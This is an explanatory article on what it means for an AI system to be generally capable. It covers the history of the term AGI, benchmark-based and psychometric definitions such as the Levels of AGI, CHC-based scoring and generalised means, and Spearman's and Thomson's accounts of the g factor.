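# Broad task competence, general intelligence, and reasoning from a general model of reality

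## Two senses of being generally capable

A computer system can be generally capable in two senses. Broad task competence means doing well on many different tasks, regardless of how the system works internally. A system with general intelligence has some ability, not tied to particular tasks, that lets it handle matters nobody prepared it for. Accounts differ on what this ability is. On one account, it comes from reasoning about everything with a single connected model of the world, so that the system's information about roads can affect its answers about schools and contracts. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a machine with general intelligence, usually at human level or above. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI.

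### The closed bridge

Suppose that on a Monday morning inspectors find a crack in a city's main bridge and close it. Four parties want advice. An ambulance dispatcher needs a route from the west side of the river to the hospital on the east side. A baker on the west side supplies shops on the east side. A head teacher on the east side is holding an exam with papers on Tuesday and Friday, and a third of the candidates live across the river. A bank has lent the baker money under a contract that requires the baker to report, within five days, any disruption of trade likely to last more than a month.

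Two computer systems advise them. The switchboard sorts questions by subject and passes each to one of four specialist programs, which cover ambulance routes, deliveries, school timetables and exam rules, and contracts. Each program keeps its own data, so on Monday an operator enters the bridge closure in all four. The city model keeps a single picture of the city's streets, vehicles, people, appointments and debts, and of how they affect one another. In the city model, the operator changes only the state of the bridge, and the system works out its answers from the updated picture.

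On Monday afternoon the two systems give the same advice. Ambulances should take the north bridge, the baker's vans should leave forty minutes early, and the school should let candidates from west of the river start up to half an hour late. The baker has nothing to report to the bank, because the engineers expect to reopen the bridge in two weeks. An examiner could ask a thousand more familiar questions, each within one subject, and still be unable to tell the systems apart, however well the answers were marked, because both would give the same ones.

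The answers come apart when matters combine in a way that no one foresaw. The detour over the north bridge runs past the school. At half past eight on Tuesday the baker's vans, the parents driving candidates in from the west bank and any ambulance on call will all be on that one street. The ambulance specialist calculates with ordinary Tuesday traffic, because its data include no exam dates, and the exam specialist has no data on ambulances. Each answers its own question competently and an ambulance gets stuck. In the city model the vans, the cars and the ambulance are on the same street at the same minute, so the jam follows from the picture, and the system can find it without anyone asking about it. (It still has to look. A picture of a whole city has far more consequences than any machine could work through.)

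The switchboard can also give contradictory advice. On Wednesday the engineers revise their estimate to six weeks. The delivery specialist receives the new estimate and now advises the baker to hire a second van until the bridge reopens. The contract specialist, which hasn't received it, still advises that there is nothing to report. The baker should not follow both pieces of advice, but nothing in the switchboard compares them. The city model contains only one reopening date, so its advice on the van and its advice on the loan cannot disagree about it. However, if that date is wrong, everything that depends on it is wrong too.

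Then on Thursday the engineers open the bridge's footway. Candidates can walk to Friday's exam. An ambulance crew can wheel a patient across to a second ambulance. The baker can push trolleys of bread over, which may mean that trade has not stopped as the contract defines it. Somebody has to decide which of the switchboard's specialists to tell, and a specialist that can only treat the bridge as open or closed cannot represent one that is open only to pedestrians. In the city model, this is one more change to the bridge, and these consequences follow if the model is detailed enough to distinguish walking from driving.

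The difference is still hard to detect from outside. After Tuesday's jam, the switchboard's owners can add a link that sends exam dates to the ambulance specialist, and questions that combine exams and ambulances will then no longer distinguish the two systems. Only questions that the builders did not foresee can do that, and an outsider seldom knows what they foresaw. It is also not obvious how many links a switchboard can have before it stops being a set of specialists.

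AI researchers have faced much the same choice when designing systems. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, lists three strategies. A hybrid project builds the separate functions first and then connects them, but they may turn out to be incompatible. An integrated project designs the overall architecture first and then the modules to fit it. A unified project starts from a single technique and extends it, but the technique may not extend far enough. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that spread the term AGI, judged that simply joining modules from different schools of AI would not work, and called for a common way of representing knowledge. But they guessed that any AGI with resources as limited as a person's would have specialised abilities too,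 and asked that it use them and its general ones "together, in a unified way". The switchboard and the city model are therefore best taken as two ends of a range, with most real designs somewhere between.

### Range and quality

Pennachin and Goertzel use "narrow AI" to mean programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as playing chess, diagnosing disease or doing algebra. General AI would solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a later volume, add that it should generalise broadly to fundamentally new areas, so competence in a long list of subjects would not be enough. The usual example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s. Peter Voss, an AI developer who has worked on AGI since about 2002, pointed out on Intel's podcast *InTechnology*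 that Deep Blue could not even play checkers. He credits the intelligence in its play to its engineers.

A system's generality is the range of tasks it can handle, and its performance is how well it handles each of them. The two vary independently. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is advanced and very useful but not at all general.

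Neither measure shows whether a system resembles the switchboard or the city model. If each of the switchboard's specialists outdid the best human in its field while the city model gave middling advice on everything, the switchboard would match the city model in range and beat it in quality on any test that kept to one subject at a time. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that deliberately grades AI systems by what they can do, not how they do it. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Morris says the choice was practical and grants that the "how" raises important scientific questions.

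### Language models, training and benchmarks

Much of the current argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

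The network's weights start out random, and pre-training adjusts them using an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the network produces probabilities for the next word, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the word that came next more probable. After "the bridge has closed, so the ambulance took the", an untrained network gives "teapot" as high a probability as "detour", and training makes "detour" the more probable of the two. Nobody types in facts about ambulances, so whatever the network comes to contain about them is there because it helped with prediction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that the task is special because good prediction takes a good deal of knowledge of the world as well as grammar. His argument leaves open whether that knowledge is a large stock of separate patterns about roads, bread,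 exams and loans or one connected picture, since either would help with prediction.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers or ratings of the network's own attempts. It can turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions, or adapt it to a particular kind of work. Improvements increasingly come from refining models after their initial training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a news report on an international scientific assessment.

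A model's weights ordinarily don't change after training. Voss, whose company sells a competing design, told Intel that the trained model is "read-only", and he regards this as a fundamental limitation. The model gets news, such as the opening of the footway, from text supplied with the question or from an external store that the surrounding software searches. The fact is then in the model's input for that conversation, but the model may or may not work out what it means for the exam, the ambulances and the loan.

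A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with one another or with people. Developers have often used human tests, such as the bar exam, as benchmarks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects in Scientific American that such tests don't distinguish a system that reproduces its training data from one with flexible ability. When a person passes the bar exam, we infer that they can do many things the exam didn't test. That inference depends on facts about people, so it may not hold for a machine with the same score.

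### Where the term AGI came from

AI researchers have wanted to build generally capable programs since the field began. One early program was called the General Problem Solver. It broke a goal into smaller subgoals, which was enough to solve some simple puzzles, but it did not learn. By the 1990s most researchers had turned to specialised problems, and some regretted the change. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, complained that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) quotes his remark at the beginning.

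The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They would be able to gain general knowledge and reason with it, and could take the place of human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. His definition does not require them to be conscious. He prepared the paper for a nanotechnology conference, and the AI researchers who later took up the phrase did not know of it.

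Goertzel and others arrived at the term "AGI" while looking for a book title. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on powerful, broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg tells much the same story in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). Voss remembers a joint decision by Goertzel, Legg and himself. Both accounts can be true if Legg suggested the term and the others agreed to it.

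Documents from the time show when the phrase "artificial general intelligence" came into use more clearly than they show who coined it. Wang, who contributed a chapter, says work on the book began in 2001. On 21 April 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky circulated another chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), and gave the book's title as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". So the new phrase was in use by that spring, though the main title still used the older one, "Real AI". That August, Voss (2002) used the abbreviation "AGI" in *Essentials of general intelligence* for a system with "the ability to learn anything".

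Goertzel avoided the existing term "strong AI" because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of something like Deep Blue. He also liked that the new term echoed the g factor, the single statistical factor psychologists use to summarise the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls the new term "a pejorative" in Scientific American because it implied that everyone outside the group was pursuing trivial aims, some of which later helped advance machine intelligence.

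A workshop with around forty researchers followed in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and annual conferences began in 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he kept these meetings neutral about method to separate the goal from any one approach. Using the term therefore did not commit researchers to a view of how a general machine should work inside.

The meaning of "AGI" has since changed in more than one way. Legg had a field of study in mind, but people online soon asked when "we" would "have AGI", and the term came to mean a kind of machine, which then needed a definition. In 1970 Minsky expected a machine that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car, but Mitchell notes that as robots kept struggling with physical objects, definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

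Many people now require superhuman performance of an AGI, while early uses of the term only allowed for it. Gubrud wrote "rival or surpass", and Goertzel's collection was about capabilities "at the human level and beyond". Agüera y Arcas observes that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, and OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Legg distinguishes three levels. His "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive things that people can typically do, "full AGI" covers everything human cognition has achieved, and superintelligence goes beyond that. He finds that people who give very different dates for AGI sometimes expect the same events but use the word differently.

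The word also raises substantive questions. If generality means range, which tasks count, and how many are needed? Does one common factor explain a machine's different abilities? Or is generality the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, and could any system be fully general in that way? What would a system need in order to use everything it knows to answer a single question, as in the closed bridge example? Must a capable agent contain a world model that it can use to work out what state things are in and what would follow from an event? Is there evidence from tests that trained networks contain such models, and does what a language model learns in one subject improve its answers in another? Could a switchboard with enough links do everything the city model does? Which of these questions must we answer before judging whether AGI has arrived, as OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that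 it may have?

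## Generality as the number of tasks a system can do

The most direct way to define generality is to count the tasks a system can do. An evaluator lists tasks, sets a pass mark for each, and calls a system more general the more of them it passes. This doesn't require looking inside the system, so the switchboard and the city model are judged by the same standard. The hard part is choosing which tasks to list, how much weight to give each, and where to set the pass marks.

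### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work" (quoted in Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate*, 2026), so the tasks it counts are those that people are paid to do.

Whether a machine does "most" work depends on how the work is weighted. Suppose an economy has ten occupations and a machine outperforms people in seven of them, but those seven account for only a third of workers and a fifth of wages. The machine then does most of the work if we count occupations, but not if we count workers or wages. The work people are paid for also changes as machines improve. Calculators are far better than people at long division, but hardly anyone now earns a living doing it, so it adds almost nothing to the count.

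Narrow systems can also be economically valuable. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. They had in mind press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September 2026 that the term "AGI" no longer had any bearing on the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a guiding idea.

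### Grading range and quality separately

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out the Google DeepMind scale mentioned in section 1. It draws six principles from nine earlier accounts of AGI, which a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists. Evaluators should grade what a system can do, not how it does it. They should assess both generality and performance, and include metacognitive tasks (those that involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill) as well as cognitive ones. They should consider what a system could do, even if no one has deployed it for that purpose, and test it on tasks that matter outside the laboratory. They should also define stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come to hold a view similar to this last principle.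 Scientific American reports that he said in 2024 that he no longer thinks of AGI as "a moment in time".

"Levels of AGI" sorts AI systems into a grid by performance and generality. Performance has six levels, from "No AI" at level 0 to "Superhuman" at level 5, where a system outperforms everyone. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, while "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. Systems are also classed as narrow or general, with general systems handling a wide range of non-physical tasks. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was an Emerging general system. Autonomy is rated on a separate scale, so working unsupervised doesn't make a system more general.

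To be Competent and general, a system has to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of the tasks. A system that beats 95 per cent of them at contract law and 60 per cent at nearly everything else is therefore a Competent general system and an Expert at contract law. Because the requirement covers only most of the tasks, a system could fail every task that requires remembering events from the previous week and still qualify.

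The count also depends on how reliably a system must succeed to be considered able to do a task. According to 虎嗅网, GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model released in September 2026, can work alone for 12 hours if it needs to succeed only half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it must succeed 80 per cent of the time. Percentiles of skilled adults don't determine the required success rate, and the grid doesn't specify which tests to use. An audit of AGI definitions, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), gives Morris and colleagues high marks for treating generality explicitly but finds no fixed procedure for choosing or revising the benchmarks, which leaves both largely to the laboratory that wrote the scale.

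Morris and colleagues sort systems into only two classes of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), argue that it comes in degrees, and divide it into five, with a zero for systems that can do nothing:

| Degree | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
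| G.2 | A family of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that call on different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | none |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task in every domain | none |

ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same grade, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much stronger and could operate a computer. Such differences appear on other scales, which measure autonomy, effect on the world and the complexity of the goals a system can pursue. The step from G.3 to G.4 depends on how one divides human thought into domains. If each of forty medical specialities counts as a domain, a system that fails at medicine fails in forty domains rather than one.

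Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, put the same dependence into a formula. They define the generality of a model $M$ as its expected performance over an environment of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the model's score on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ gives the probability of meeting each task. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on ambulance routes and 0.5 on contracts. If half its questions are about contracts and the rest are about ambulance routes, its generality is 0.7. In a law office where nine questions in ten are about contracts, the same model's generality is 0.54. So a claim that one system is more general than another has to specify $Q$, and two people who disagree about $Q$ can disagree about the ranking without either being mistaken.

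### Ten domains, ten points each

By Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, an AGI is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence on which psychologists have based most of the major intelligence tests. The theory is based on a century of statistical research into which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. It groups many narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze, under a few broad ones, such as visual processing.

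"A Definition of AGI" scores AI systems on ten broad abilities worth ten points each, so that a score of 100 per cent means AGI. It gives scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
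| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | problems that habit doesn't cover | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and updating information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
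| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The points within a domain show where a model falls short. GPT-5 lost three points in reasoning, all on two narrow abilities. It earned half the points for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) and none for adaptation, which was tested by asking it to work out how to sort cards when told only "right" or "wrong". In retrieval, both models earned four of the six points for producing ideas quickly and none of the four for avoiding made-up facts.

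The most striking result is that both models scored zero on memory storage, where the tests are easy for people. An examiner might ask a model how a draft novel it was shown yesterday ends, or ask it to lay out a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Neither model could do this, because their weights stayed fixed after training and each conversation started afresh. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia.

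*A Definition of AGI* calls the usual workarounds, long inputs and search tools, "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one domain to cover for a weakness in another. It argues that they become too inefficient and unwieldy for work that builds up context over weeks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's successor to the levels, would not mark a model down for them, since it recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules. It accepts the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software around it, just as a calculator can raise a person's arithmetic score without making them more intelligent.

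AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) shows how much the harness can matter. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A few days of similar engineering might have raised GPT-5's score of zero considerably. Anyone counting the tasks the model could do would then have to decide whether it had acquired a memory or been given a notebook, though the difference is partly a matter of words.

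In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the zeros are scores for models from 2023 and 2025, and we can't infer from them how Astra would do. That September, AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, collected Astra's results on other proposed tests and found that nobody had directly tested it on some of the dimensions. It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. For example, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra formalised and checked it.

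The scoring leaves a good deal to judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, with examples, and let anyone grade a model on them using the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition harder to exploit than a fixed set of questions, but two graders may reach different totals. Equal weights are a choice as well, as the authors say, and they make a quick reaction time worth as much as a fifth of one's mathematics. (Each has a place in CHC, which was built to describe differences between people. All but a few of the people psychologists test can remember yesterday.)

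### What an average hides

A system could score a total of 57 by being mediocre at everything, or by being excellent at half the abilities and very poor at the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory, and they ask people to report the ten scores along with the sum. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores because doing so assumes what he calls compensability, meaning that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. He thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, as an engine needs all of its parts.

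His alternative uses the generalised mean. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

and the exponent $p$ sets how far high scores can compensate for low ones. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the scores. With $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity only the lowest score counts.

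A system with domain scores of 90, 90 and 10 has an arithmetic mean of 190 divided by 3, or 63. The product of the scores is 81,000, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is 43. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of 1/90, 1/90 and 1/10. That average is 0.041, so the harmonic mean is 25. A system that scored 63 in all three domains would have a mean of 63 by all three methods. Under the geometric and harmonic means, a point gained in the weakest domain also raises the overall score more than a point gained elsewhere. Raising one of the 90s to 100 increases the harmonic mean by less than half a point, while raising the 10 to 40 increases it from 25 to 64.

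Fourati applied this to the two OpenAI models. GPT-5 scored 58 with the arithmetic mean (a point above the published total), 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. GPT-4 scored 27 with the arithmetic mean and 0 with the other two. He then averaged each model's results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gave 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

The low figures are largely due to the zero for memory storage. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero too. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and the 16 depends on how tiny it is. With GPT-5's published scores, replacing the zero with 1 on the 100-point scale gives a geometric mean of 39, and replacing it with 0.01 gives 24. Nothing about GPT-5 makes one of these figures the right one. Fourati also imagines a successor that scores 30 for memory storage and the same as GPT-5 on everything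 else. Its arithmetic mean would be 60, its geometric mean 54 and its harmonic mean 49, so without that one gap GPT-5's profile is not especially uneven. He takes the jump as a sign of how much one bottleneck matters. That is fair if the missing ability holds back all the others, but this is an assumption built into the formula, so the jump can't confirm it.

The method has a different problem with ordinary benchmarks, where a low score may only mean that the questions are hard. Fourati lists the results of several late-2025 models on 17 of them. The harmonic mean works out at 61 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, against an arithmetic mean of 72, and at 11 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, against 58. Most of GPT-5.1's drop comes from its scores of 3.5 per cent on a benchmark for finding things on a computer screen and 1 per cent on one of very difficult contest mathematics. The screen score looks like a real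 gap, but most well-educated adults would also do terribly on the mathematics, and we don't usually count that against their general intelligence.

Dhar and colleagues make a related criticism of averages. Two systems can have the same mean score even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest, and the mean can't be used to predict how either will do when the mix of tasks changes. They propose arranging tasks by difficulty and measuring how widely a system's successes are spread along that scale, with a small spread counting as high generality. This reflects people's expectation that a general system shouldn't fail easy tasks. Used alone, though, the measure favours weak systems, because a system that solves everything up to a low difficulty and nothing beyond it has a smaller spread than one that solves everything up to twice that difficulty.

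Burnell and colleagues also divide cognition into ten faculties, though not the same ten, and compare a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They don't calculate an overall score. A system above the median on all ten would do at least as well as half of the sample on every faculty, without strengths in some making up for weaknesses in others. So far they have plotted only hypothetical systems, because good tests are scarce for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition.

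### A table of answers

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a system could pass every task on an agreed list and still have no intelligence. He imagined a machine for holding typed conversations of up to an hour. Two parties can type only finitely many strings of characters in that time, and the programmers have stored every string in which the machine's side of the conversation makes sense. When the examiner types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block held that all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are, and passing a finite test of behaviour doesn't guarantee that a system is intelligent.

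One reply is that nobody could build the table. If the examiner can choose from a thousand sensible remarks at each of a hundred turns, the table has to cover $10^{300}$ conversations, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block anticipated this reply. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, so he needed only a machine that could exist in principle. His argument works against anyone who defines intelligence as passing the test. It is much weaker against someone who treats the test as evidence about machines that people can build, because Block's machine is not one of them.

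A real machine that doesn't look up its answers must produce them by some other method that fits in limited space. Hector Levesque's *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009) illustrates this with addition. A table of every sum of twenty ten-digit numbers would need $10^{200}$ entries, but a program of a few lines gets them all right by adding digits and carrying, as the structure of the problem requires. Compressing a huge table into a small program requires finding regularities in what the table describes, so a program that correctly answers an enormous variety of questions has captured some of the structure of its subject.

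This reply justifies using task counts only if the questions are new to the system. It is physically possible for a model that saw the test items during training to store those few answers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest rewording questions to check whether the score drops, and Burnell and colleagues want tests that developers never see.

We also can't tell from compression alone what kind of structure the system has found. It could be a heuristic, a rule that gives right answers over a limited range without representing why they are right. The rule "If the patient is west of the river, go by the north bridge" replaces thousands of entries in a table of routes but contains nothing about cracks or engineers. The structure also doesn't have to connect different subjects. Suppose each of the switchboard's four subjects can be in any of a thousand situations. Four separate tables,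 totaling 4,000 entries, cover every question that stays within one subject. Questions that depend on two subjects would take another six million entries, and questions that depend on all four would take a trillion. The more freely an examiner combines subjects, the less a builder can rely on storing the answers separately, and the stronger the case that a successful system is working out how the subjects affect each other.

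Most task lists contain few questions of this sort. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that their domains overlap in use, since following a film takes hearing, sight and working memory together. Two of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose, problem solving and social cognition, are included to test the others in combination. These are combinations of abilities, whereas the jam outside the school on Tuesday came from a combination of facts. A system with excellent sight, hearing and memory could still plan the ambulance's route without considering the exam dates. To detect that, examiners have to ask about ambulances and exams together. A system that answers well on each subject but badly on the pair lacks integration. A good answer on the pair is weaker evidence that a system has it, since someone may already have added that link.

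## Generality as a common factor behind different abilities

People who are better than others at one mental task tend to be better at other mental tasks too, a pattern that a count of tasks doesn't capture. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and summarize it with the g factor, or g. "General" here refers to how abilities vary together from one person to the next, not to how many abilities there are or how good anyone is at them, so a group of people who were bad at everything could still show a strong g factor.

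### Spearman's pupils

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in schoolchildren in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He compared preparatory-school pupils' ranks in four subjects with their musical talent and with the smallest difference in pitch they could hear. He expressed each comparison as a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

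| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and pitch discrimination correlates more closely with Classics than with music. The correlations also tend to shrink from left to right and from top to bottom, except that maths correlates slightly more closely with music than with pitch. Spearman expected this pattern if a single common ability were all that connected the scores, because the correlation between any two scores would then be the product of their correlations with that ability. For example, if Classics correlates with the ability at 0.9, French at 0.8 and music at 0.6, then Classics and French should correlate at 0.72, Classics and music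 at 0.54, and French and music at 0.48. He concluded that different intellectual activities all draw, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

Rough measurements weaken correlations, so Spearman also estimated how strong they would have been with perfect measurements. At a village school, ratings of the children's intelligence correlated at only 0.38 with their ability to tell apart tones, shades and weights. His correction raised this to almost exactly 1, and he inferred that intelligence and fine perception have the same common element. But the correction relied on estimates that were also rough, and at the preparatory school it produced an impossible correlation of 1.04.

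### Extracting a first factor

To extract a first factor from such a table today, a statistician usually starts by converting the scores on every test to a common scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average.) With $K$ tests, the total variance is then $K$. The next step is to give each test a weight and add up each person's weighted scores. Principal component analysis finds the weights that make these totals differ as much as possible between people, on condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. If the variance of the resulting totals is $\lambda_1$, the first factor's share of the total variance is $\lambda_1/K$. When every two tests correlate at the same value $r$, the weights are all equal and

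$$\frac{\lambda_1}{K} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

The share ranges from $1/K$ when the tests are unrelated to 100 per cent when they agree perfectly. Spearman used a different calculation, but applying this one to his table gives a $\lambda_1$ of about 4.1 out of 6, or 68 per cent.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first factor in people typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.47 would give 52 per cent. Spearman's table gives a higher share, partly because four of his six measures were school subjects. A researcher can raise the share by choosing similar tests. The formula also shows that the share is little more than the average correlation in another form, so a high share adds no evidence about causes beyond the correlations themselves.

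### Four explanations of one table

Krakauer separates psychometric g, which is a statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain why the tests correlate. The regularity is well established. Independently assembled sets of tests yield g factors that correlate above 0.95, and g predicts education, job performance and health. These findings don't settle whether a single capacity explains the regularity. A cost-of-living index, for example, is also reliable and useful for prediction, but it doesn't cause prices to rise.

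Dhar and colleagues use "realism" to mean the assumption that a model's scores derive from an inner property called intelligence. They argue that evaluators can do without it, because an average over tasks is well defined whatever produces the scores. In their formula for realism, a model's score on each task depends on a list of numbers describing the model's inner state. If the list has as many numbers as there are tasks, it can fit any set of scores. Realism is therefore informative only if a short list, ideally a single number, can account for scores on many tasks.

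Spearman's explanation needs only one such number. Suppose each of three test scores is the sum of a common capacity and a part specific to that test, and the two parts vary equally between people. Each pair of tests then correlates at 0.5, and by the formula the first factor explains 67 per cent of the variance.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that similar tables can arise without any common capacity. In a simple example, three independent mental processes, A, B and C, each have a variance of 1. One test uses A and B, another uses B and C, and the third uses A and C. Each score is the sum of the two processes used, so each test has a variance of 2. Any two tests share one process, which gives them a covariance of 1 and a correlation of 1 divided by 2, or 0.5. The first factor again explains 67 per cent of the variance, although no process enters all three tests.

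Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, made the same point with dice. If one test's score is the total of $n_1$ dice, another's is the total of $n_2$, and $c$ of the dice count towards both, the two scores correlate at

$$r = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

Thomson and his students used dice to simulate ten tests taken by 36 imaginary boys. For each boy they threw 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards one test only. The other 36 each counted towards several tests, but never more than five. The resulting correlations passed Spearman's check for a general factor with an average of 1.04, where 1 meant a perfect fit. Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, since he had shown only that Spearman's calculations couldn't distinguish one general factor from many overlapping ones.

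Spearman correctly objected that the overlaps were prearranged. But *A Sampling Theory of Ability* (2016), an old textbook chapter reissued online, adds that factors overlapping at random produce the same orderly table. This idea became the sampling theory, which holds that each test samples from a large stock of small processes and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009), nearly a century after Thomson's dice experiment.

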